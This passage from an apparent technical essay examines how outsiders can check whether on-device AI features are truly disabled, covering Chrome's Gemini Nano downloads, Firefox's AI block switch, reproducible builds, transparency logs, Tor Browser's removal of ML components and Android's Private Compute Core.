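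The name of the enabled feature suggests that Chrome could also download the model without such a request, and later evidence from Chrome's source code supports this. Windows Report's *Google Is Testing a 'High-Engagement Signal' Trigger for Chrome's 4GB AI Model* describes a proposed change that would make the background download wait for signs that the person uses AI features. Before the proposal, the download started automatically on every eligible device, and the proposal left the code for doing so in place. Hanff was probably right about the trigger, but repeating the experiment with a profile that visited no websites would have been a cleaner test.

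None of this evidence shows that private data left the Mac. Hanff's legal complaint is that Google breached the European Union's ePrivacy Directive by storing the file without consent.

### Deleted files and Google's setting

Hanff also collected reports from Windows users who had deleted the weights and found them back on the disk. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reproduced this on a Mac, where the file returned within minutes. The reporter's second Mac and a colleague's laptop didn't have the file at first, but it appeared on one of the reporter's machines shortly after an update to Chrome 148. Two people with the same browser could therefore inspect their computers on the same day and get opposite results.

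Google answered that it had offered Gemini Nano in Chrome since 2024, and that the model powers "important security capabilities like scam detection" and developer tools without sending data to the cloud. It added that in February 2026 it began introducing a setting to turn off and remove the model. "Once disabled, the model will no longer download or update," Google told Engadget.

Hanff had missed this setting, as Engadget pointed out. Hanff's original article said that people could make a deletion permanent only through Chrome's experimental options, by company policy or by uninstalling the browser. But on 8 May, three months after Google began introducing the setting, Android Authority's *How to remove Gemini Nano from Chrome* (2026) reported that many users still didn't have it.

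In a reply on That Privacy Guy, Hanff insisted that the setting had appeared only after the model was already on the disk. The evidence doesn't fully support this. Chrome's files listed the background download and the setting as enabled under the same rollout, which suggests that Google turned both on together by remote configuration. The files don't show which became active first, and nobody had opened the settings page in that profile. Even if the setting was there from the start, a user would have had only about a day between the profile's creation and the model's arrival to find it.

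Turning off on-device AI leaves other AI features running. Chrome 147 had an "AI Mode" button in its address bar, and Hanff reports that it sends everything typed there to Google's servers without using Gemini Nano. Thurrott's *Google Clarifies How Chrome's Built-In AI Features Use Local Storage* quotes Google's warning that some AI features don't rely on the local models and may still run after the models are removed. A user who checks only that weights.bin is gone could miss these features.

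### The words that disappeared from the settings

According to the setting's description in Chrome 147, the browser could use on-device AI models "without sending your data to Google servers". The description in Chrome 148 omitted those words. Reddit users noticed the change, and editors at the German technology news site heise online confirmed it on their own Mac for the report *Chrome*.

In another post on That Privacy Guy, Hanff argued that the deletion had only three plausible explanations and that all of them showed bad faith. The statement might have been false all along. It might have been true but about to become false, because Google was changing how the feature worked. Or Google's lawyers might not have wanted to defend it in court.

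The last conclusion goes too far. A company that removes a promise before changing its product is at least keeping its description accurate, though it should tell the people who relied on the old one. Heise online suggested a more ordinary explanation, that the change might have to do with the Prompt API, which lets websites use the model. *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security company TrendAI, reports that any website with an encrypted connection can run Gemini Nano without asking the user for consent. The website can send the model's answers to its own servers, which are Google's if Google owns the site, so the old wording could be misleading even if Chrome itself sent nothing.

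Hanff publicly asked Parisa Tabriz, who leads Chrome at Google, why the words had gone. Neither Hanff nor heise online reports an explanation from the company, and heise online called the purpose of the change unclear. Google still told Engadget in the same week that the model worked "without sending your data to the cloud", which makes it less likely that Google had decided the claim was false. File inspection can't test that claim, because the weights on the disk show where the model can run but not where its output goes.

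### Whether the setting holds over time

There is some evidence that the setting works at first. Android Authority's guide includes a Reddit user's demonstration that turning it off deletes the weights. For Android Authority's *Google reveals how much free space Chrome wants to install local AI* (2026), a writer checked a Mac in August with on-device AI turned off and found that Chrome took up about 1.5 GB in total, too little to include a 4 GB model. But the article doesn't specify how long the setting had been off or how many updates Chrome had installed since.

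No one appears to have published a test that tracks the setting over weeks of use and several updates. People have complained about Chrome's older experimental options, known as flags. The user vvanglro hulk (2025) wrote in *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* that the files kept returning after changes to the Gemini Nano flags, but did not make clear which flags were off. Android Authority warned that an update might reset the flags. Neither report shows a fault in the newer setting.

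A proper test would need two similar computers, because the model file can be missing for reasons unrelated to the user's choice. According to Google's help page, as revised by August 2026, Chrome downloads the model only if the computer has about 20 GB of free space, an unmetered internet connection and sufficiently fast hardware. Chrome also deletes the model automatically if the disk becomes too full, or if the computer or its user has failed to meet Google's other conditions for 30 days. A laptop with 15 GB free could therefore lack the file whichever setting its owner had chosen.

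Both computers should meet the requirements and have the weights file at the start. The tester turns the setting off on one and only deletes the file by hand on the other. If the file returns on the second computer but not the first, that is evidence that the setting works, because the return shows that the conditions for a download exist. The tester should then load a page that tries to use the model on each computer, since this is one of the documented triggers. The tester should repeat this after each update, for longer than the 30-day limit, and use the macOS log of file changes to catch any copy that Chrome downloads and removes between checks. The main expense would be the two laptops.

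### Microphones and muted apps

The files on a device show whether a model can run, and processor activity shows whether one is running. Sensor activity can show whether a feature is collecting sound or pictures. Phones and laptops often display a dot or light when an app uses the microphone or camera, but the dot normally comes from the operating system, and it doesn't show what the app does with the data.

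Mute buttons in video-conferencing apps raise the same problem as an AI switch. In *Are You Really Muted?* (2022), Yang, West and colleagues examined what popular apps did with the microphone after the user pressed mute. They attached analysis tools to the running programs and followed the raw sound from the audio driver, the software that operates the microphone, through the app and towards the network.

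Some apps kept reading the microphone the whole time the user was muted, while others read it at intervals. An app may have a legitimate reason for this, such as reminding people that they are talking while muted. But one app also sent statistics about the sound to its vendor's telemetry servers.

To find out what such statistics could reveal, the researchers intercepted the outgoing data and trained a classifier to recognise six background activities, including cooking, cleaning and typing. Its macro accuracy, which weights each activity equally, was 81.9%, compared with about 17% for random guessing. The experiment didn't recover anyone's speech, and the apps have changed since 2022. But it shows that the vendor could still learn something about the room when a user was muted and other people in the meeting heard nothing.

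This kind of tracing follows private data inside the program, so it can show how the program handles that data when the other readings can't. A traffic capture would have shown only some encrypted telemetry, and a microphone dot would have stayed on during the call anyway. But the method is laborious, since researchers have to repeat it for each app, and it covers only what the program does while they are watching.

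### Detecting a live microphone from outside

*TickTock* (Ramesh, Hadi and colleagues, 2022) describes a device that can detect whether a laptop's microphone is on without relying on the laptop's software. The digital microphones in most laptops need a clock signal, a steady electrical pulse that times each measurement. The laptop supplies this signal only while the microphone is recording. The cables and connectors that carry it leak a weak electromagnetic signal, which a probe held near the right part of the case can pick up.

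The researchers tested their prototype on 30 popular laptops running a variety of programs, and it detected the state of the microphone on 27 of them. Silence from the probe is therefore weak evidence that the microphone is off until the tester has turned the microphone on and checked that the probe picks up a signal from that laptop. After that check, silence is good evidence, because malicious software can hide the dot on the screen but can't easily record sound without the microphone's clock signal.

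TickTock can't identify which program is using the microphone or why. If a user turns off a voice assistant and the probe still detects the microphone's clock signal, the cause might be the assistant, a video call or malware. The user would have to close other programs one at a time to narrow down the cause.

### Covers and physical switches

Opaque tape over a laptop's camera blocks its view whatever the software does. The camera's output then no longer depends on what is in front of it, which achieves noninterference for this one source of data, on every run, without any inspection of the program. The tape ensures only that an AI feature gets no new pictures from that camera, and the feature may still be on.

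Sound is harder to block because it passes through tape and, to some extent, walls. Some laptops have a physical switch for the microphone. If the switch breaks the electrical connection, no software can restore it. But some switches only signal software to stop recording, and the two kinds look identical from outside. A test recording made with the microphone switched off will reveal a switch that does nothing, but not one that blocks ordinary apps while leaving the microphone available to the operating system. To detect that, someone has to examine the circuit or use a probe like TickTock's. A device may also have a second microphone that the switch doesn't disconnect.

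Do, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Physically-intuitive Privacy and Security*, argue that vendors should build sensor controls whose effect people can see and understand. They note that many people distrust the mute buttons on smart speakers and the lights beside webcams, and can do so even when the control fully works. Some owners unplug their speakers to be sure, but then have to wait for them to restart before using them again.

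Do and colleagues propose that people should control a sensor by a direct physical action, that they should be able to perceive whether it is on, and that it should turn off when they no longer intend to use it. The last principle addresses a problem with tape, which people often forget to put back after a call. The researchers illustrate the principles with three prototypes: a smart webcam cover, a microphone that works only when the user deliberately powers it, and an identification tag that others can read only on demand. They report that each prototype increased users' trust compared with existing products.

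However, trust is a poor measure of whether a control works. Do and colleagues define trust as users' confidence that the control does what they expect, and that confidence can be misplaced. For example, they note that people buy metal-lined wallets to stop strangers from reading their contactless cards, but metal sleeves may not fully block the signal. A vendor that adopted these principles would still need to let outsiders test the hardware.

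The proposal is also limited to data collection by sensors and leaves out what happens to the data afterwards. Many AI features don't need a sensor. Gemini Nano can help rewrite an email or summarise a web page using text already in the browser, so there is no sensor for the user to cover.

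## Source code and reproducible builds

A test on a device covers only the conditions under which someone ran it. A program's source code also shows what the program would do under other conditions, such as in another country or on a faster computer. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can find the AI switch in it, trace what the switch does, and look for AI features it doesn't turn off.

### The code behind "Block AI enhancements"

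On Searchfox, the code for Firefox's settings page connects the master switch to a function named updateAiControlDefault. When the user confirms the block, this function does four things:

1. It goes through a fixed list of six features (the five that Mozilla's controls covered at launch, plus Smart Window) and calls another function, block, for each one.
2. It sets browser.ai.control.default to "blocked". This is a preference, a named setting that Firefox stores in the user's profile.
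3. It sets extensions.ml.enabled to false, which stops browser extensions from using the AI models that Firefox provides.
4. It records in Firefox's telemetry that the user turned the block on.

The last step suggests that Mozilla did use telemetry to work out that about 1% of users had turned AI off.

The block function is in a second file on Searchfox. It writes "blocked" into the feature's own preference and then runs the feature's own blocking code. If an employer controls the feature through a company policy, which can force it to stay on, the function stops before doing either. If the feature's own code failed, for instance because Firefox couldn't delete a model, the preference would already contain "blocked", and the settings page would display that word. There is no evidence that this happens in practice, but the label alone doesn't prove that the blocking code succeeded.

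The template for Firefox's six AI features, which is on Searchfox, includes a programmers' comment that blocking a feature "typically triggers" the deletion of downloaded models. The comment has no effect on what Firefox does, so a careful reader has to open the blocking code of all six features.

### Features the switch misses

Tracing the code that the off switch controls won't reveal a feature that the switch doesn't affect. To find one, the reader has to start from the code that runs AI models and work back to everything that uses it. According to Mozilla's *Architecture*, a guide to Firefox's AI code, features start a model through a component named MLEngineParent, so that is the obvious place to start. The reader also needs other starting points, because translation has a separate engine and the sidebar chatbot runs on another company's servers.

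Firefox's semantic history search finds pages in the user's history by meaning instead of exact words. It runs a model on the titles and descriptions of up to 10,000 visited pages and stores a list of 512 numbers for each. Mozilla's code allows this only if the preferences browser.ml.enable and places.semanticHistory.featureGate are both on, the computer has enough memory and processor cores, and the user's language and country are on a list, which by default covers English in seven countries. A tester in Berlin could inspect a laptop for weeks without seeing the feature run, but could find these conditions by reading one source file.

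The master switch's function changes neither preference. Mozilla's guide for administrators lists the preferences that its AI controls affect, but includes neither. So it seems that someone can block AI enhancements and still have a model on their device processing their browsing history. To be certain, a reader would have to confirm that the blocking code for the six features doesn't change these preferences either. This applies at least to Firefox's test versions, where Mozilla turned the feature on from version 145, according to *Enable Semantic History Search in Nightly and Beta*, by the developer mak. It may reflect a narrow definition of "off" rather than a bug, because Mozilla could regard the feature as ranking, which its definition of generative AI excludes.

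Shortly before Firefox 148 came out, a developer reported in *blocking chatbot should also hide page entrypoint* (Mardak, 2026) that blocking the chatbot left an "ask AI" entry in the page's right-click menu. A separate preference controlled that entry. Mozilla fixed the bug within about a day and checked the fix in a test version of Firefox 148.

Preference names can also mislead readers. Many people who dislike AI had been turning off browser.ml.enable by hand, but the chatbot stayed available, as julienw pointed out in *browser.ml.enable doesn't control the control menu nor the sidebar's AI chatbot*. Tor Project's *Drop AI and machine learning components*, a discussion among Tor Browser developers, notes that Mozilla renamed pdfjs.enableML to pdfjs.enableAltText, so a search for "ML" no longer finds it. Both problems were accidental and occurred in code that Mozilla publishes. A programmer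 who wanted to hide a path among Firefox's millions of lines could make it much harder to find.

### Matching the code to the installed program

Even a perfect reading of the code shows nothing about a particular laptop until someone matches the code to the program installed there. A reproducible build makes this possible, because anyone who compiles the same source code gets the same file, bit for bit. The check works like this:

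1. The vendor publishes the exact source code of a release, with the versions of the compiler, libraries and settings that it used.
2. A rebuilder, someone independent of the vendor, recreates that environment on another computer and compiles the code.
3. The rebuilder downloads the vendor's release and sets aside its digital signature, which only the vendor can produce.
4. The rebuilder compares the hashes of the two files.

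If the hashes match, the published source accounts for everything in the vendor's file. If they don't, the rebuilder can use a program such as diffoscope to find out where the files differ. The cause is usually innocent, because compilers and packaging tools pick up all sorts of details from the computer they run on. The reports of Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that finds and fixes such problems, and Mozilla's records contain many examples:

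| Source of variation | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | Build date printed in a program's manual | Use a fixed date |
| Time zone | Output of the font editor FontForge | Use a fixed time zone |
| Folder path | Debian's version of Firefox | Build in the same folder, or remove paths |
| File order | Files packed in whatever order the disk lists them | Sort them first |
| Downloads during the build | Translations for the search tool grep | Fix their versions in advance |
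| Speed measurements | Firefox's optimisation data | Publish the measurements |
| One-time keys | Signature files for Firefox's encryption library | Leave them out of the comparison |

Speed measurements delayed reproducible builds of Firefox longer than any other obstacle. *Deterministic Firefox Builds* (Szorc, 2018) announced that two Linux builds of Firefox 60 in Mozilla's official environment were identical. But the versions Mozilla shipped to users also went through profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler uses measurements from a trial run to decide which parts of the program to speed up. The resulting file differs each time because the measurements differ on every run.

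Mozilla then began publishing the measurements so that rebuilders could use the same ones. Hommey (2019), in *Reproducing the Linux builds of Firefox 68*, describes a rebuild that used them. A few differences were unavoidable because the rebuilder can't create Mozilla's signatures and doesn't have the access keys for outside services that Mozilla includes in its releases. Comparing hashes fails in such cases, and someone has to examine and explain each remaining difference.

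The Windows and Mac versions weren't reproducible at the time. Both require development kits that Mozilla isn't licensed to redistribute, although rebuilders can get them from Microsoft and Apple. Szorc's bug report on the whole effort, *Deterministic, reproducible, bit-identical and/or verifiable Linux builds*, has been open for more than twelve years.

Firefox ships the code behind its settings page, including the AI switch, as readable JavaScript in an archive named omni.ja. A user can unpack the archive and compare the switch's code with the published version without compiling anything. This comparison doesn't cover the compiled part of Firefox, which runs the JavaScript and could in principle treat it differently.

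### How often rebuilding works

The match is most convincing when several independent parties confirm it. Eich (2014), then Mozilla's chief technology officer, called in *trust but verify* for people in different regions, with different political interests, to rebuild Firefox regularly and raise an alarm if their files differed from the official ones. A dishonest vendor would then have to corrupt every rebuilder, because a single honest one could expose the difference.

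Debian, a free operating system that many others build on, has gone furthest towards this. In May 2026, according to Reproducible Builds, its release team began blocking new packages (units of software) from the next stable release if an independent rebuild doesn't match Debian's copy. It also blocks updates that make a reproducible package unreproducible, though it may grant exceptions. The rebuilders check the files that Debian distributes. Earlier tests compiled each package twice in a laboratory and compared the results, which can show that a package is reproducible but can't reveal a compromised build server.

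F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps, checks reproducibility when it publishes an app. To study how well these results last, Nanni, Malka and colleagues tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that F-Droid had once confirmed as reproducible (*Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, summarised in the July 2026 Reproducible Builds report). They succeeded with 83%, and 94% of those came out identical, so about 78% of the original set still passed. In most of the failures, a component the app needed was no longer available. Rebuilders should therefore check a release when it comes out, or keep copies of everything that went into it.

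The results are much worse for PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. The same report covers *No Snake Oil*, in which Dietrich, Sun and colleagues tested two automatic rebuilding tools on 12,180 popular releases. The rebuilt files were identical to the published ones for 15.4% of the first tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of the second's. The researchers also wrote a program to compare files while ignoring harmless differences. Counting only rebuilds from equivalent source code, it accepted 60.2% of the first tool's and 78.9% of the second's. Anyone who relies on these higher figures also has to trust that the differences the program ignores are harmless.

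### Making sure everyone gets the same file

Suppose ten rebuilders confirm that the browser on a vendor's website matches its source code. The vendor could still use automatic updates to send one journalist a different, validly signed version that none of the rebuilders would see.

A transparency log closes this gap. It is a public list whose entries nobody can secretly change or remove. The vendor adds the hash of every release, and the user's device installs an update only if it comes with proof that its hash is on the list. Rebuilders watch the list and try to reproduce every entry. The vendor can still make a special version for the journalist, but must put its hash on the public list before the journalist's device will install it.

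The proof is short because the log combines hashes in pairs. Let h₁ to h₄ be the hashes of four releases, and let H be the function that computes a hash. The log publishes a single value for the whole list:

R = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that h₃ is on the list, the log supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The device combines them with h₃ and checks that the result is R. Changing any entry would change R. Doubling the list adds one hash to the proof, so a list of about a million releases needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at the usual 32 bytes each.

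The operator of the log could cheat by showing the journalist one list and the rebuilders another. The two lists would have different values of R, so devices need a way to compare the value they receive with the one others receive. Tor, the anonymity network that Tor Browser uses, already gives all its users the same document listing the network's servers. *Questions about Tor reproducibility* (Ritter, 2021) mentions proposals to add the hashes of browser updates to that document, which would make it hard to single out one user for a different update.

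Such logs could also be useful for records other than software releases. The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to record events. Reproducible Builds quotes a message from Colin Winter, who points out that this rule doesn't require that outsiders be able to verify the records haven't been altered since.

### A compiler that adds what the source lacks

All the rebuilders could agree and still be wrong if they used the same corrupted compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described how this could happen in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

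Thompson's attacker first changes a compiler so that it recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password to the compiled version. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this, so the attacker adds a second trick, which makes the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both tricks into the new compiler. The attacker compiles this version once, installs it, and deletes both tricks from the source. The source code of both programs is now clean, but every compiler built with the corrupted one inherits the tricks. In the same way, a compiler could recognise the code of an AI switch and leave out the part that blocks the feature.

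David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, brings in a second, unrelated compiler. Let s be the source code of the suspect compiler A, and let T be the unrelated one. Write X(s) for the file that compiler X produces from s. The method assumes that compilation is reproducible and that A compiles its own source into an exact copy of itself, so A(s) = A. The tester then carries out two steps:

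1. Compile the source with the unrelated compiler, to get B = T(s).
2. Compile the same source with the result, to get C = B(s).

B will differ from A because T translates source code into different machine instructions. But if A contains none of Thompson's tricks, A and B are both faithful translations of s and should produce the same output from the same input, so C = B(s) = A(s) = A. If A does contain the tricks, C will differ from A, because A wasn't used to produce C. The attacker can escape detection only if T contains tricks that produce exactly the same corrupted file. T doesn't have to be fast or free of other faults.

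Wheeler's 2009 dissertation proves this formally and demonstrates the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler deliberately corrupted in Thompson's style. The method detected the corruption. It shows only that a compiler matches its source, so someone still has to read that source. For AI switches, a corrupted compiler is probably a minor worry, since a dishonest vendor has much easier options, such as changing the settings remotely.

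### Removing the code

Tor Browser's developers first disabled Firefox's chatbot by turning off a preference. Before version 15, they debated whether to do the same for Firefox's other AI features. In the discussion cited earlier, the Tor Project objected that Mozilla might drop or rename preferences, and that they didn't always work in Mozilla's code, so every release would need an audit. The developers also considered asking Mozilla for a central control over all AI features, an idea they called "Optimistic approach, haha". Mozilla introduced one a few months later, but it wouldn't have been enough for them if it does leave history search running.

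The Tor Project's *Machine learning to let go* lists eight features to disable, including semantic history search. The developers removed two whole components of Firefox, "ml" and "genai". They also turned off and locked the related preferences, partly because some would cause errors if a user turned them on. They then opened menus, grouped tabs, searched the history and tried several other actions to check that nothing else had broken. The stable version of Tor Browser with these changes came out in October 2025.

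It is much easier to check that an AI feature is absent from a program than that it is present but switched off. To confirm that a feature stays off, a reader has to find every path to it in the source code and show that each one checks the right preference, whatever values the other preferences have. If the feature is absent, the reader can look for its files in the source code and then check that the release was built from that source. Tor Browser's developers make this second check possible by maintaining reproducible builds, and they treat failures as bugs. For example, the change list in Tor Project's *New Release* (2025) includes a report that the new Android version was not reproducible.

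Removal takes continuing work, though, because Tor Browser inherits a year's worth of Mozilla's changes at a time. For version 15, its developers reviewed about 200 of those changes for effects on privacy and security. In March 2026, Wilkes (2026) had to repair Firefox's translation code because it depended on a file in the deleted component. That file was the template for Mozilla's AI controls, so the code for those controls had made removal harder.

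The removal wasn't complete either. The developers kept part of the translation component because too much other code relied on it, and they postponed a decision on cld2, a program that identifies the language of a page. Cld2 is a statistical classifier trained on samples of text, so someone who counts all machine learning as AI would say Tor Browser still contains some.

### Are published local models "un-auditable"?

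The Tor Project's *New Alpha Release* explains the decision by calling machine-learning systems "inherently un-auditable from a security and privacy perspective". It also says the developers didn't want to appear to recommend these systems.

One objection is that many of these models run entirely on the user's device and anyone can download them. Mozilla's *On-device AI models in Firefox* presents local processing as a way to protect privacy. The program that runs the models is open source, and the model files come from public collections maintained by Mozilla and the company Hugging Face.

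The objection holds for data leaving the device. Model weights are just numbers, and a model can't open a network connection by itself. The surrounding program controls what goes into the model and where the output goes. If that code sends a summary only to the screen, the summary stays on the device whatever the weights are. Someone reading the code can check this without understanding the model, provided the program has no flaw that a malicious model file could exploit.

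But the Tor developers are right that the model's behaviour can't be checked by reading it. Someone could train a translation model to mistranslate one politician's name, and nobody would find that by reading hundreds of millions of numbers. Testing might find it, if the tester happened to try that name. The developers acknowledged that they accept plenty of Firefox code without checking it, but said that they "always could read and verify this code". The model's behaviour can also affect privacy when the program acts on the output, for instance by sending a search query that the model suggested. So "un-auditable" is too strong for a model whose output stays on the screen, but fair for one whose output influences what the browser does next.

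### What a matched build leaves out

A rebuilder who reproduces Firefox exactly has still checked only part of its AI system. Other parts arrive separately, through a remote configuration service named Remote Settings and through download servers:

| Part | How it reaches the user | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| The switch and the features' code | Firefox itself | Read it and match it to the release |
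| Programs that run some of the models | Separate download | Rebuild them with Mozilla's scripts |
| Choice of model and its options | Remote Settings | Read the current values |
| Model weights | Mozilla's or Hugging Face's servers | Compare hashes and test the output |

Firefox checks the hash of the separately downloaded programs before running them. This protects users from a tampered download server, but the hash comes from Remote Settings, so the check doesn't constrain Mozilla. Mozilla's *Models management* explains that the company can replace a model "without changing Firefox's code" by entering a new version in Remote Settings. Users' browsers then download the new version.

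Remote changes can also turn a feature on or off. According to the template on Searchfox, an AI feature's default state may depend on "rollout status", meaning how far Mozilla has got with introducing it. A feature left at "Available" may therefore become active without the user changing anything. "Blocked" is safer, because Firefox stores the user's choices separately from the defaults and gives them priority. To be sure that a block lasts, a reader would have to check that remote instructions cannot overwrite those choices too.

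Automatic updates make verification harder even when a vendor uses no remote configuration, because each one replaces a program that people have checked with one that they haven't. The list of six features in the code described above is already out of date, as Mozilla's guide for administrators now also includes speech recognition and custom widgets. A device could wait to install an update until, say, three rebuilders had confirmed it, but this would delay urgent security fixes. The rebuilders would also confirm only that the update matches its source code, so somebody would still need to read what had changed.

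Outsiders can't read or rebuild the complete source code of closed products, such as Microsoft's Edge or the software in most televisions. Chrome is a partial exception, since Google publishes most of its code but adds private components. Specialists can still study the compiled program, but this is slow. A transparency log would help them even without source code, because it would show that the program they studied was the same one everybody else had installed.

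## Keeping the AI component away from the network

Someone has to read and match the source code again after every update. A vendor can remove much of that work by cutting the AI component off from the network, so that it can read the user's data but can't send it anywhere. The claim that nothing leaves the device should then hold whether the feature is on or off, and a checker can focus on the boundary around the component instead of all the code inside it.

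### Android's Private Compute Core

Google introduced the Private Compute Core in 2021 as an isolated area of Android for AI features that handle especially sensitive data. 9to5Google (2026) lists several, including Live Caption, which subtitles whatever the phone is playing; Smart Reply, which suggests answers to messages; and a cough and snore detector.

Many of the features belong to a closed-source package named Android System Intelligence. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022), Google's technical description, lists more than fifty permissions that the package requests, including access to the microphone, camera, location, contacts, call log and text messages. Internet access isn't among them. Android doesn't let an app open a network connection without that permission, and features in the Private Compute Core have not had it since Android 12. Anyone can check this in a few minutes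 by connecting the phone to a computer and listing the package's permissions with adb, Android's debugging tool.

A component without internet access could still pass data to an app that has it, so Android also limits which packages the component can exchange data with. In 2022, the list for Android System Intelligence covered the packages for Bluetooth, contacts, telephony, media and the phone's own interface, plus an app named Private Compute Services. A checker has to consider whether data could leave the phone through any of these, especially Bluetooth, which can carry data without the internet permission. AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano on phones, has a similar list. According to Google's *Gemini Nano*, that list can change only with a full Android update, so Google shouldn't be able to extend it by remote configuration.

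Private Compute Services is the features' route to Google's servers. Google publishes most of its source code, and the app offers only a few kinds of request:

| Request | Purpose | What Google's server should learn |
|---|---|---|
| Download | Fetch a model that is the same for all users | Which file the phone wanted |
| Private information retrieval | Fetch one item from a database | That the phone fetched something, but not what |
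| Federated learning and analytics | Improve models and gather statistics | A combined result from many phones |

Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021), the description published with the code, also lists a newer kind of download that can check a file against a transparency log.

Private information retrieval relies on encryption that allows a server to calculate with numbers it can't read. In a simple version, the database holds items d₁ to dₙ and the phone wants dₖ. It sends n encrypted numbers b₁ to bₙ, of which bₖ is 1 and the rest are 0. The server computes the encrypted form of

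b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + … + bₙdₙ = dₖ

and returns it for the phone to decrypt. The server has done the same work on every item, so it can't tell which one the phone wanted.

For federated analytics, each phone computes a result from its own data and hides that result before sending it. Suppose two phones have the results a and b and share a random number r. One sends a + r and the other sends b − r. Each message looks random, but the server can add them to get a + b. Google's system uses a more elaborate version of this to combine results from many phones, often thousands.

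The total still depends on what is on the phones, so analytics doesn't satisfy noninterference. It offers a weaker protection, in which one person's data have only a small effect on what Google sees.

### From an incoming message to a download

*Private Compute Core Architecture* describes Smart Reply in enough detail to follow the data. Suppose a friend writes to ask for an address:

1. The message appears on the screen, and Android passes its text to Android System Intelligence, unless the user or the messaging app has blocked this.
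2. Android System Intelligence picks out details such as names and addresses and prepares possible replies. It holds the data in memory for a short time.
3. The suggestions appear in the keyboard, but Android System Intelligence draws them itself, so the keyboard app can't read them.
4. The user taps a suggestion, and its text goes into the messaging app, which has its own internet access.
5. When Smart Reply later needs a newer model, it asks Private Compute Services, which downloads the file and can record the request in a log.

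The keyboard can detect how many suggestions are displayed. If the list shrank with every letter the user typed, a malicious keyboard could use the changing number to guess the hidden text. Smart Reply therefore stops filtering the suggestions after a few keystrokes.

The download in the last step should contain nothing from the friend's message. Analytics is harder to check. Google's public code includes the rules for which data Smart Reply may use for statistics, but closed-source code enforces them, so someone reading the public code can't tell whether the feature follows them.

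Android also has a setting called "Personalize using app data". Turning it off stops the operating system from giving screen text and most other app data to these features. This is a better design than a switch inside the AI feature, because Smart Reply can't use text it never receives, and the code that withholds the text is open source.

### The log

Google's *Check your Android System Intelligence network data usage* explains how to open the log of requests. The user turns on developer mode by tapping the phone's build number seven to ten times, then finds the log several menus down. Recording is off by default, so users can't look up what the phone sent before they turned recording on.

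A test version of Android released at the end of August 2026, Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4, made the log easier to find and more detailed. As Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside your phone* (2026) reported, the Privacy Dashboard gained a "Data logging" page for data leaving the Private Compute Core. The user can choose between two levels:

- **Limited** records a subset of the data for up to three days or 100 MB.
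- **Detailed** records the complete raw data for up to 12 hours or 100 MB, after a warning that they may include sensitive personal information.

The user can download or delete the recordings and read summaries for particular features. Google has since published the platform code for this version, as it announced in *Android 17 QPR2 is live in AOSP*.

When raw data is available, a tester could display a message containing a canary string, use Smart Reply for a while, then download the recording and search it for the string, all without an interception proxy. As with decrypted traffic, the search would miss a message that the feature had encoded. A 12-hour recording also has only a one in 60 chance of catching an upload that happens once every 30 days.

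### What the user still has to trust

The Private Compute Core protects users from a carelessly built or deceptive AI feature as long as the operating system is trustworthy, because Android controls whether a package may use the network and Google's software writes the log. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) point out that a malicious operating system vendor could read the user's files, send out a hostile update and "forge user-facing evidence". They exclude this case from their analysis because it amounts to a compromise of the whole operating system.

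A traffic capture made outside the phone does not depend on Android. But the phone contacts Google for many other reasons, so an encrypted upload missing from the log would probably look like any other connection to Google.

Chung and Badhe, who both work at Google, also rated AICore on a scale from 0 to 3, using only public documents. AICore got a 2 for not keeping users' requests, because Google has published a specific design for this. A 3 would have required tests of whether the design works. Chung and Badhe couldn't rate how well AICore tells users about data that take another route, because the documents don't give enough information.

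Their paper also stresses that AICore's isolation doesn't extend to the apps that use it. A note-taking app can ask Gemini Nano for a summary, receive it from the isolated service, and upload both the note and the summary over its own connection.

The published code also has to match the app on the phone. Google says that Private Compute Services relies on a few components that "remain closed source", so outsiders can't rebuild the whole app from public code. Google's transparency log for its apps covers versions released after 1 May 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. Each entry contains an app's name, version and hash. By adding an entry, Google claims that the file is an official Google app, but not that it matches any published source code. The log could therefore help expose a version made for a single user,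 but not an undocumented function in the app that everyone received.

In 2022, Google invited outsiders to examine the code and report back, so that its own documentation would not be "the only source of analysis". Four years later, Google employees still write much of the detailed public analysis.

### Software that doesn't need a server

Users don't have to rely on the vendor's boundary if they can disconnect the program from the network themselves. This is practical only if the program works offline, which was one aim of *Local-first software* (Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues, 2019), a proposal from the research lab Ink & Switch. Under the proposal, the main copy of a user's work would be on the user's own device, and servers would hold only secondary copies. Its seven ideals are that software should respond without delay, work across several devices, run with or without a network connection,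 support collaboration, remain usable for decades, protect privacy by default, and leave the user in control.

The optional network matters most here because it lets the user block the connection and keep working. Long-term usability also helps, since a program that still works after its maker has gone out of business can't depend on the maker's servers. Under the privacy ideal, any server that stores a copy of the user's data should keep it encrypted and be unable to read it, which would also limit what a vendor could do with the data. Kleppmann and colleagues warned in 2019 that a cloud company can feed its users' documents into its machine learning systems.

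Local-first software may still send data, because working across devices and collaborating both require it. The software is designed to save changes made offline and send them when a connection returns. It may also exchange them over Bluetooth or local Wi-Fi, which blocking internet access alone wouldn't stop.

### Blocking the connection for good

A permanent block goes further than the brief disconnection the EFF suggests. The program can't send anything, so the user doesn't need to find out whether it would. The user only needs to test whether the program is still useful, which anyone can do by using it for a few weeks.

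The result is only as reliable as the network block. A firewall on the same computer depends on the operating system, and macOS once let Apple's own apps bypass such firewalls. A virtual machine with no network adapter is more reliable, if it shares no folders or clipboard with the rest of the computer. A separate laptop that never goes online is more reliable still. In each case, the user has to consider what else could carry data out, such as a synchronised folder or a document that the user later emails.

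If the user lifts the block, the program may send everything it has saved, so a tester who recorded no traffic during the block can't rule out a later upload. The device in the earlier example, which turns speech into text and compresses it to 18 KB an hour, would produce about 3 MB in three weeks of listening for eight hours a day. It could send all of that within seconds of reconnecting.

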